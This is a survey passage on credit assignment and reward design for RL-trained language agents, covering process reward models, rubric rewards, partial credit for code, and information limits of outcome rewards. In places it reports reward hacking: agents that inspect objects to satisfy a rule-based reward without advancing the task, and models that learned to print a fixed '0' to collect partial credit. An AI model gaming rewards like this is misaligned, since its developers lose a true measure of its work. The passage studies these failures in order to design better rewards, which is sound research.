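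On WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases get low scores and searches get high ones. Suppose two purchases score 0.1 and 0.3, and two searches score 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, so both purchases fall below it and both searches lie above it. Training on such differences from the average taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. In the example, the better action in each pair then gets +0.1 and the other gets −0.1.

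Replacing the model with a simple rule worked badly. The rule rewarded any valid action that had an effect and was not a repeat. After 60 updates, the agent succeeded in 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. It had learned to look around and examine things, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task.

DM-PRM is less general than its name suggests because each environment needs its own question, and the ALFWorld question includes an explanation of which kinds of move count as useful. Jev's training data are unknown, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had already learned about these benchmarks. Jev also has access to the outcome of each attempt. Fan and colleagues found that the kind of action explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, so the scores don't just reflect success or failure. They acknowledge,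 however, that adding these scores to the reward could change which policy is best.

### Testing a possible turning point

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProVer, which combines a judge model with sampled continuations. The judge uses little compute but may be wrong, so ProVer uses it only to choose which turns to test with continuations, which are accurate on average but need much more compute. The judge reads a successful attempt, searches the failed attempts at the same task for recurring difficulties, and picks a short run of turns that may have led to the success. ProVer then restores the environment to its state just before those turns and samples several continuations, and does the same from the state just after them. The estimated advantage of the turns is the success rate from after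 them minus the success rate from before them. If three of eight continuations succeed from before and six of eight from after, the estimate is +0.375. When the estimate is positive, ProVer adds a multiple of it to GRPO's advantage for those turns. Otherwise, it adds nothing.

The judge therefore only chooses which segment to test. In a 30-turn attempt, running nine continuations from the start of every turn would take 270 runs, while testing one segment takes 18. Testing still requires returning the environment to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a live website.

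Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and search questions. Averaged over the three, ProVer improved on GRPO by 9.91% for the smaller model and 7.12% for the larger. These are relative gains, so if GRPO had solved 70% of tasks, a 9.91% gain would bring it to about 77%. ProVer also had a higher average than GiGPO, two forms of segment-based resampling, a method that used a judge's scores directly, and GRPO with as many extra rollouts as ProVer used for testing. The last comparison shows that the gain did not come only from generating more attempts.

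Using only positive estimates creates a bias, however. Suppose the chosen turns had no effect, leaving the chance of success at 0.5. With four continuations from each point, chance alone would produce an average bonus of about 0.14 after ProVer discards the negative estimates. More continuations shrink this error, but it doesn't average out over rollouts. ProVer also looks for turning points only in successful attempts, so it can't credit useful turns in a group where every attempt failed.

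### Dividing a turn's credit among its tokens

Even correct turn credits can have the wrong effect on training, because the algorithm adjusts probabilities token by token. If the loss averages over all tokens in a batch, a longer action contributes more terms and can outweigh a more valuable one. For example, a six-token action with a credit of +0.6 contributes 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, while a three-token action with a credit of +1.0 contributes 3 × 1.0 = 3.0.

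Ma and colleagues correct this by averaging first over the tokens of each action and then over actions, so the two contribute 0.6 and 1.0. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this change alone raised the success rate of an existing method, SERL, from 88.5% to 89.8% on ALFWorld, from 78.6% to 80.0% on WebShop and from 42.3% to 44.7% on ScienceWorld.

A theoretical disadvantage of the correction is that dividing by length weakens the penalty on each token of a long bad action. Dr. GRPO fixed this problem for whole responses. The plain policy gradient doesn't divide by length, because an action's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the gradient multiplies the action's advantage by that sum. The risk is smaller here because Ma and colleagues average only over the command, which is usually short, and treat the agent's reasoning separately.

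Their full method, FACTOR, sets each action's credit before dividing it among the action's tokens. A small value model, trained on continuations from two restored points in each rollout, supplies the credits, which always sum to the rollout's advantage. FACTOR then gives the environment's reply to a copy of the policy, as in self-distillation, and uses the change in each token's probability to set that token's weight. The weights are never negative and average 1 within each action, so they can change how much credit each token receives but can't reverse its sign. For example, if an action has a credit of −0.5 and its three tokens have weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 2.1, the tokens receive −0.15, −0.3 and −1.05, which still average −0.5.

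| Version, 7-billion-parameter model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4% | 64.3% | 35.5% |
| SERL | 89.8% | 80.0% | 44.7% |
| FACTOR with the same credit for every action | 89.9% | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| FACTOR with the same weight for every token in an action | 92.2% | 80.8% | 46.8% |
| FACTOR with action credits shuffled | 90.8% | 82.5% | 44.9% |
| FACTOR | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |

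These are averages of three training runs. SERL already uses a teacher that is given the environment's responses, so most of FACTOR's lead over GRPO does not come from its own additions. On average, assigning credit to actions mattered more than dividing it among tokens, which made no difference on ALFWorld. Shuffling the action credits hurt performance most on ScienceWorld but did not hurt it on WebShop, so the gain on WebShop can't depend on matching credits to the right actions. FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL, but only 1.25 times as much time.

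VETTA combines turn and token credit without restoring earlier states. One critic makes both kinds of prediction, and each token receives

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \bar A^{\text{tok}}_k\right),$$

where $k$ is the turn, $j$ the token and $\bar A^{\text{tok}}_k$ the average token advantage in that turn. If the turn's advantage is 0.4 and its tokens have advantages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the result with $\alpha = 1$ is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, which averages 0.4. Without subtracting the average, the tokens would receive 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, and the turn's success would count twice. Unlike FACTOR, VETTA can give a token negative credit in a turn with a positive advantage.

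With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, subtracting the average raised success from 55.0% to 72.8%. The best version that used only one kind of credit reached 68.0%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA scored 95.5% on ALFWorld, slightly above Turn-PPO's 94.3%, and 76.0% on WebShop, slightly above GiGPO's published result of 75.2%. VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the language model's 28 layers. On ALFWorld, this cut the critic's time per training step from 152 to 20 seconds, and the agent did better than with the full critic.

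Training could also give more credit to the command than to the reasoning before it. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, found that commands made up less than 16% of the tokens their agents wrote. Their method, ActFocus, reduces the weight of reasoning tokens and gives extra weight to uncertain tokens in the command. With PPO, it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success on WebShop from 22.7% to 36.7%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model's success on Sudoku from 16.2% to 81.4%. This seems to conflict with ECA's result, where crediting the query alone did harm. But ActFocus changes the weight of the outcome credit, while ECA adds a separate credit for evidence, and neither study tests the other's design. The results may also differ because choosing a search query takes more planning than choosing a move in a small puzzle.

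### How far the results carry over

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, tested on ALFWorld, WebShop and search questions. These tests suit the methods because rooms and web pages recur, which helps GiGPO, and because a simulator can return to an earlier state, which ProVer and FACTOR need. ECA's agents could search only three times, whereas software agents often take dozens of turns.

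The best methods are also too close together to rank. ALFWorld's standard test of new rooms has 134 games, so a 90% success rate has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points from the choice of games alone. Baselines also differ between papers. GRPO with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scores 72.8% on ALFWorld in GiGPO's paper and 66.3% in the DM-PRM experiments. Chen and colleagues report variation between repeated tests of one trained model, which does not measure how much a second training run would differ. The large gains over GRPO are more convincing because several teams found them independently. But a GRPO baseline that keeps groups with identical rewards is weaker than the improved versions that followed DAPO.

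Work on terminals and software is at an earlier stage. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions and edit files through shell commands. Nearly every state can be unique, so they group commands by grammatical structure rather than grouping states, ignoring details such as file names. One part of their method, A³, compares the average reward after a type of command with the average for all attempts with a similar history.

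The researchers compared A³ with GiGPO and with GSPO, which gives the whole rollout the same credit. GiGPO did worse than GSPO on seven of nine measures, as one would expect when states rarely repeat. On questions from ShellOps, the researchers' own benchmark, A³ answered 46.5% correctly, compared with 25.5% for GSPO and 26.0% for the untrained model. Since GSPO did not improve on the untrained model, A³'s lead may partly reflect a baseline that failed to train. On operating-system tasks from an older benchmark, GSPO scored 61.4% and A³ scored 58.6%. Attempts were limited to six steps, which is short for terminal work.

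For repairing real software, SWE-MILE proposes giving credit for reaching milestones, and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) proposes copying the environment partway through an attempt to obtain process rewards. SWE-MILE also describes two simpler approaches. SWE-Shepherd trains a process reward model on rough labels, such as whether the agent opened relevant files or repeated itself, but uses it to choose actions after training. G-RA rewards well-formed tool calls only once the final reward passes a threshold, which limits what an agent can gain from them in a failed attempt. On real bug fixes, SAO's token-level critic outperformed GRPO by a much smaller margin than turn-level methods do in simulated homes and shops.

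## Rubrics and partial credit instead of right-or-wrong rewards

A right-or-wrong reward is hard to apply to open-ended answers such as medical advice, which have no single correct wording. Programs can be tested, but with this kind of reward, a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets the same zero as one that doesn't run. Developers can use a graded reward in both cases. They usually score open-ended answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge model checks, and they can score programs by the share of tests passed.

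A graded reward distinguishes between whole rollouts more finely than a right-or-wrong reward. Alone, it does not identify which tokens earned the grade, because GRPO still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a medical answer scores below its group's average because it left out a warning, training makes all its tokens less likely, including those that state the correct dose. Rubric scores can also be wrong, because a rubric adds a new reward instead of redistributing the outcome reward.

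### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. Given a reference answer, the models listed an average of seven or eight criteria per question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a *pitfall*, meaning an error to avoid.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because rapid correction can cause harm. The table shows a shortened version of the rubric, with the weights Gunjal and colleagues gave each label.

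| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids giving the full amount without mentioning the risk | Pitfall | 0.9 |

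A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The weights here add up to 5.3, so a response that meets both essential criteria and one important one, and avoids the pitfall, scores 3.6/5.3 = 0.68. Some rubrics give undesirable properties negative weights instead. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the absolute value of that weight when the response avoids the property, which has the same effect.

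Checking every criterion separately takes about 120 calls to the judge for 16 responses and an average of 7.5 criteria. Developers can instead show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating did best overall in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, but separate checks let developers see which criterion lowered a score.

A rubric can also come from the instruction alone. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a model read several responses of varying quality to an instruction, worked out how they could fail, and turned the failures into yes-or-no questions weighted by importance. The judge scored each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. Judges are bad at exact checks such as counting letters, so a small program also tested the item where possible.

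Experts can write the criteria too, though their time is scarce. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a single rubric with four criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the names and dates in the question. Before training, they checked that the judge's scores agreed with the experts' grades.

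### Learning from attempts that all fail

Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, but a rubric scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A right-or-wrong reward gives all four 0, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. The rubric scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.224, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training then moves the model towards the higher-scoring attempts, even though they also failed.

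Groups like this can dominate training when the right-or-wrong standard is strict. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that only 21 of 6,000 responses scored above zero under a pass-or-fail reward. Even a response with a rubric score of 0.92 got zero. With graded versions of the reward, 62.2% of responses scored above zero. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models failed to learn to produce the desired text from a sparse reward if they had almost never produced it before reinforcement learning.

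*Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) used a rubric reward to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 3,000 tasks involving tools such as calendars, databases and email. The reward was the share of essential criteria that an attempt met, so meeting three of five earned 0.6. On MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, the pass rate rose from 7.7% to 17.3% at a threshold of 0.75, and from 15.8% to 31.9% at a threshold of 0.5.

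The experiment had no run with a binary reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from partial credit. MCP Atlas also scores attempts with rubrics similar to those used in training. Dumitru and colleagues argue that without partial credit most batches would have given no gradient, since over 85% of attempts did not fully solve their task. But if attempts at every task had a 15% chance of success, about 73% of groups of eight would contain at least one success. Their claim would hold only if groups were small or successes were concentrated in a few easy tasks.

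### Rubrics compared with other graded rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared rubrics with a judge that rated each response from 1 to 10. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% higher on the science questions of GPQA. In a smaller experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

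| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the simplest judge and the best rubric, and turning that answer into criteria adds the other 4.2. A longer list of criteria helped more than careful weighting. Training with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric and 38.8% for the full rubric without importance labels. Criteria written for each question worked better than generic ones.

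In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini both assigned the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. GPQA avoids this problem because it is multiple-choice, but the gain there was much smaller.

The checklist experiment used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. Checklist training raised the share of requirements that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met on InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it to 76.1%. Checklist training improved the model on all five benchmarks, whereas each ready-made reward model helped on some and hurt on others. One of these reward models did clearly better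 than checklists on AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation.

These two studies support rubrics over vaguer judgements, but they don't compare grading with a right-or-wrong reward, because every method in them started from a graded score.

### Graded and binary rewards on the same task

Experiments that do make this comparison give mixed results. Bansal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries. *AdvancedIF* (2025) covers instructions with several requirements, *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) covers question answering with tools, and *R3S* (2026) covers translating mathematics problems into other languages.

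| Study | What the graded reward measured | Graded | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Rank of the passages found, plus the experts' rubric | 74.0% | 68.0% |
| *AdvancedIF* | Share of the criteria met | 53.6 | 58.1 |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | Word overlap with the reference answer | 48.2 | 48.0 |
| *R3S* | How well the model solved the translated problem | 46.8% | 47.4% |

The binary reward in the search experiment was 1 if the answer appeared in the top ten passages. Training with it barely improved on prompting a model to rewrite the question, which put the answer in the top three passages 67.9% of the time. Searching with the original question did better, at 71.9%. Before training, only 6.5% of groups of eight contained different binary rewards. Grading the search results raised this share to 41.4%, but accuracy only matched the 71.9% achieved without rewriting. Adding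 the rubric raised the share slightly, to 44.6%, and accuracy to 74.0%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that varied rewards are not enough, and that whether the model learns anything useful depends on the content of the criteria.

In most of the tied groups, all eight rewrites probably succeeded. Bansal and colleagues found that all eight failed in 18.3% of groups, so if the two figures describe similar groups, all eight succeeded in about 75%. The graded reward therefore helped largely by ranking successful queries, rather than by learning from failures. The researchers developed the method for finance but tested it on general questions with known answers.

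*AdvancedIF* compared two rewards based on the same rubric, one that gave partial credit and one that gave credit only if the model met every criterion. The model did best with the all-or-nothing reward, and an equal mix scored 55.7, between the two. The researchers suggest that the strict reward teaches the model to satisfy the whole rubric, which is also what their benchmark measures.

The strict reward worked here, but responses in the heart experiment almost never earned it. The difference may be due to how often the model meets each criterion. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria and the model meets each one independently. If it meets each 90% of the time, 43% of its responses pass all eight, and nearly every group of eight responses contains both successes and failures. If it meets each only half of the time, 0.4% of responses pass, and about 97% of groups contain no success.

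A single level of partial credit may be enough. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) gives a reward of 0.5 to repairs that run but don't fully solve the problem. When the researchers removed this level partway through training, the share of repairs that compiled fell from 87.8% to 84.3%, and the share that were correct fell from 48.0% to 47.5%, a change too small to mean much.

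### Credit for passing some of the tests

The most careful comparison of the two kinds of reward is in programming. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding programs only for passing all tests with rewarding them for the share of tests they passed. Everything else stayed the same, including the 16 programs per problem and the 768 updates. The table gives the percentage of new problems that the trained models solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

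| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all tests | One attempt, share of tests | 16 attempts, all tests | 16 attempts, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early learning with GRPO on the first model, but the advantage disappeared. By the end of training, it made almost no difference to single-attempt scores in three of the four comparisons and lowered the score in the fourth. With 16 attempts, it lowered scores in all four comparisons by about two points.

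The partial rewards were varied, with at least three different values in 77.5% of the groups that had any difference in reward. Li and colleagues therefore examined the direction of the updates. They took 392 problems for which the model had written no fully correct program, applied one small update from each group, and measured whether a known correct solution became more likely. Its likelihood hardly changed, because updates from different programs in the same group pushed in opposite directions.

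In one problem, a program must multiply every number in a grid except one and return the remainder after division by 12,345. One program multiplied everything into one enormous number and then divided, and it passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another took a sound approach but had a bug and passed fewer tests. Partial credit favoured the first program, although the second was closer to a correct solution. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 classify the failed programs. In 57.4% of the problems, at least one program with an unhelpful approach had a positive advantage while one that needed only a small fix had a negative advantage. Unlike the measured updates, this percentage depends on what DeepSeek-R1 counted as a small fix.

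Giving harder tests more weight did not help. The first model scored 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16. *Beyond Binary* (2026) similarly found that using the share of tests passed as the only reward did worse than an ordinary outcome reward, whether or not the tests were weighted by difficulty. Its method, VeRPO, also corrects for how the partial scores are distributed.

*RefineRL* (2026) sets the reward to the square of the share of tests that a program passes before its first failure. With ten tests, a program that first fails after passing five gets 0.25 instead of 0.5, and one that first fails after passing nine gets 0.81. Early tests are often easy, so squaring leaves more of the reward for finishing the problem.

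Partial credit can also start before any test passes. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints any output. The remaining 0.4 depends on the tests. This partial credit helps a model that often produces nothing usable, but the model can easily get it without solving the problem. In *Agnostics* (2025), models that received 0.2 for programs that ran but gave a wrong answer learned to print a fixed "0".

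### When the score ranks attempts wrongly

A rubric can also score a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and one is that the final answer is correct. A wrong answer that meets the other four scores 0.8, while a right answer that meets only two of those four scores 0.6, so training favors the wrong answer.

Weights make this less likely but don't prevent it. Under the bicarbonate rubric, a response that never recommends the safe dose but meets every other criterion scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81, while one that recommends the dose but misses the three important criteria scores 0.60.

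*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) notes that adding up points also discards information, because responses that meet different criteria can receive the same total. A fixed weight reflects how much a criterion should matter, but not how well it separates the current attempts. The paper's method estimates each response's quality from its whole pattern of passes and failures, using a statistical model from educational testing that accounts for some questions revealing more than others about a student's ability. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO on average over four sets of rubric tasks.

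GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a separate problem. Suppose four attempts receive rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.00866, so the last attempt's advantage is 0.015/0.00866, or about +1.73. A single success among three failures receives the same advantage.

| Rewards | GRPO's advantages | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 |
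| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.005, −0.005, −0.005, +0.015 |

A judge could easily give the same response 0.50 on one reading and 0.52 on the next. GRPO would then train on this noise as strongly as on a real success. Binary rewards from a reliable checker don't have this problem, since equally good attempts tie and contribute nothing.

Averaging several readings doesn't solve the problem either. If the four attempts are equally good, averaging shrinks the differences between their scores, but the division enlarges them again. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, keeps the second group's advantages 50 times smaller than the first's. Rounding scores to the nearest tenth would turn 0.50 and 0.52 into a tie. The checklist experiment avoided the problem by discarding pairs of similar responses.

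### Putting correctness first

One remedy is to withhold all reward when a response falls short on essential criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if the response only partly meets two or more essential criteria. Otherwise the response receives its usual weighted score. If correctness is the essential criterion in the five-criterion example, the wrong answer gets 0 and the right one keeps its 0.6. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall violation similarly cancels the credit for the answer and for the other criteria.

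But if all four attempts at a hard task fail an essential criterion, they all receive zero again and the model learns nothing from them. A gate therefore suits tasks where the model already sometimes meets the essential criteria.

Another option is to combine a correctness check with the rubric and give the check more than half the weight. A wrong answer then can't outrank a right one, and the rubric only affects the ranking between answers that are both right or both wrong. With weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for the rubric, the right answer in the example scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 and the wrong one scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Unlike a gate, this method still ranks the attempts when all of them are wrong.

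GRPO's division partly undermines this arrangement. When all the attempts in a group are correct, they differ only in their rubric scores, and the division scales even small differences up to full-sized advantages. Four correct answers with rubric scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 again produce an advantage of +1.73 for the last one. The algorithm has to leave out the division to keep the rubric a minor tie-breaker.

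Partial credit can also fade as the model improves. Li and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed for the first 256 updates, then switched to a binary reward for passing every test for the remaining 512. The first model reached 40.6% in one attempt and 57.8% in 16, about the same as with the binary reward throughout, so the switch removed the harm from partial credit but brought no further gain. This schedule depends only on the number of updates. A finer version could multiply the partial credit for each problem by the share of attempts that failed, so that it counts fully when every attempt fails and not at all when none do. VeriGate is the extreme case, since it uses step scores only in groups with no correct answer.

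### Where a binary reward remains preferable

A right-or-wrong reward is the better choice when a reliable check covers the whole goal and the model already passes it sometimes. The programming and *AdvancedIF* results fit this description. When the answers in too many groups all get the same reward, developers can first try larger groups or dynamic sampling, which don't change what the model is rewarded for.

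Binary rewards also need less measurement. *R3S* judges a translated mathematics problem by letting a model try to solve it. The binary reward checks only whether at least one attempt succeeds, while the graded reward needs an estimate of accuracy, which is noisy when it comes from few attempts. The researchers give this as the reason the binary reward worked better. The two kinds of reward can also be combined across tasks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which using binary rewards for problems with checkable answers and rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either alone.

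Partial credit is safest when the score measures the goal itself. *What Broke & Why* gives the example of locating an object in an image, where the reward can be the overlap between the predicted area and the true one. More overlap means a better prediction, whereas a program that passes 84% of its tests may still need a complete rewrite.

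## How much information an outcome-only reward leaves out

A right-or-wrong reward contains at most one bit of information, whether the rollout has 500 tokens or 500,000. One *bit* is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the reward provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is the entropy of the reward.

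| Chance of success | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

A rare success is very informative, but nearly all rollouts are predictable failures. A problem the model solves 99% of the time also gives only 0.08 bits per rollout.

### The case that outcome rewards are inefficient

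Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report, derives a limit on what a policy gradient can learn from one rollout. The update is the rollout's advantage multiplied by a direction in parameter space. The direction has billions of components, but the model can compute it from the text alone, without knowing the reward. Only the advantage depends on what the task rewards. If $G$ is the update and $F$ is the unknown rule that decides which answers earn a reward, then

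$$I(G; F \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{advantage}).$$

The left side is the information that the update contains about the rule, given all earlier training. An advantage with $B$ possible values has an entropy of at most $\log_2 B$ bits, so the limit doesn't grow with the length of the rollout or the size of the model. Thinking Machines notes that this limit may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that also trained an agent to predict its environment's replies could learn much more from each attempt.

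The report tested a related prediction with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small number of added parameters. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even the smallest version, which added 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, worked as well as training every parameter. In supervised training on large sets of written responses, the small versions fell behind once they ran out of capacity. The bit count explains the difference, since training on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits, and even DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million. The experiment shows that learning from outcomes needs little capacity, but it did not test whether a denser signal would have produced a better model.

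In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares outcome rewards with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. He estimates that pretraining offers up to 16 bits of information per token at first and about 3 bits for most of training. With an outcome reward, a 10,000-token reasoning rollout offers less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token agent rollout offers less than 0.000001. Ord suspects that models trained with outcome rewards will improve greatly on the tasks they are trained on but gain fewer unplanned abilities than they did from pretraining.

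Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described reinforcement learning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw". In his example, three of 100 attempts at a mathematics problem are correct. The 100 rewards contain at most about 19 bits of information. Karpathy also objected that training rewards the wrong steps in the three correct attempts, though that error averages out over many attempts.

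### Why a few bits can be enough

The bit count is only an upper limit, as Ord points out, and some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is of little use. The main answer in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) is that most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to any particular task, while all the information in the reward concerns the task. This could explain why reinforcement learning sometimes produces strong gains in as few as ten updates.

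Suppose a model knows 1,000 ways to approach a type of problem, and only one works. Identifying that one takes about 10 bits of information, and might take the model from almost never solving such problems to almost always solving them. But a model that picks approaches at random needs 1,000 attempts on average to find the right one, whereas a teacher could point it out immediately.

According to the essay, reinforcement learning depends on a strong starting model because outcome rewards contain too little information to teach a language from scratch. Developers first train the model on text that resembles the task, so that it succeeds some of the time and has less left to learn.

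Another of the essay's arguments is weaker. It relies on the fact that training a model to imitate its own correct answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives a training signal on every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which answers were correct. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the first policy-gradient update is the same as imitating the correct answers. The argument therefore compares two ways of using the same information.

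More bits do not guarantee better learning either. A program scored on ten tests can receive any of 11 rewards, which allows up to 3.5 bits. But in the programming experiments described earlier, rewarding the share of tests passed brought no lasting gain over a right-or-wrong reward.

### Pooled and imported information

A single failed outcome does not show which step caused the failure. If every step is equally likely to be at fault, finding the decisive error takes two bits of information in a four-step solution and more than nine bits in a 670-step solution. A method that assigns precise credit from one rollout must get the information missing from the outcome from another source.

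A value model gets its information from earlier rollouts and, if it starts as a copy of a language model, from pretraining. Its prediction depends only on that training and the text so far, so it adds no new information about the current attempt. But 10,000 earlier rollouts may have provided up to 10,000 bits, and the value model combines what it learned from them and applies it to the current one.

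Other methods add information that the answer check doesn't provide. A person who marks the third step as wrong supplies the missing two bits directly, even if every attempt at the problem fails. But if the judgement is wrong, collecting more rollouts does not correct it.

| Source of credit | Information added to the rollout's own reward | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Value model | Outcomes of earlier rollouts | Its predictions may be wrong |
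| Resampling | Outcomes of new continuations | Small samples are noisy, but the noise averages out |
| PRM trained on outcomes or continuations | Outcomes of other attempts | It may blame the wrong step |
| PRM trained on human labels | People's judgement of each step | Labels may be wrong, and new text may be unfamiliar |
| Rubric | Knowledge of the rubric's writer and the judge | Criteria may be incomplete or misapplied |
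| Stronger teacher | The teacher's knowledge | The teacher may be wrong or prefer another method |
| Entropy weighting | None, only the model's own uncertainty | Uncertain tokens may not affect the answer |

A method can pool information without redistributing the reward. PRIME's implicit PRM, for example, pools information by learning only from outcomes, but it adds a learned reward. A critic given the reference answer uses imported information, but at λ = 1 it supplies only a baseline.

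### When total rewards reveal the value of each step

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps.

In their main setting, an older policy has produced a fixed set of $N$ rollouts with $H$ steps each. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only the total for each rollout. It looks for step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then gives these to any algorithm that needs a reward at every step. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the expected reward of a new policy is at most a constant times

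$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

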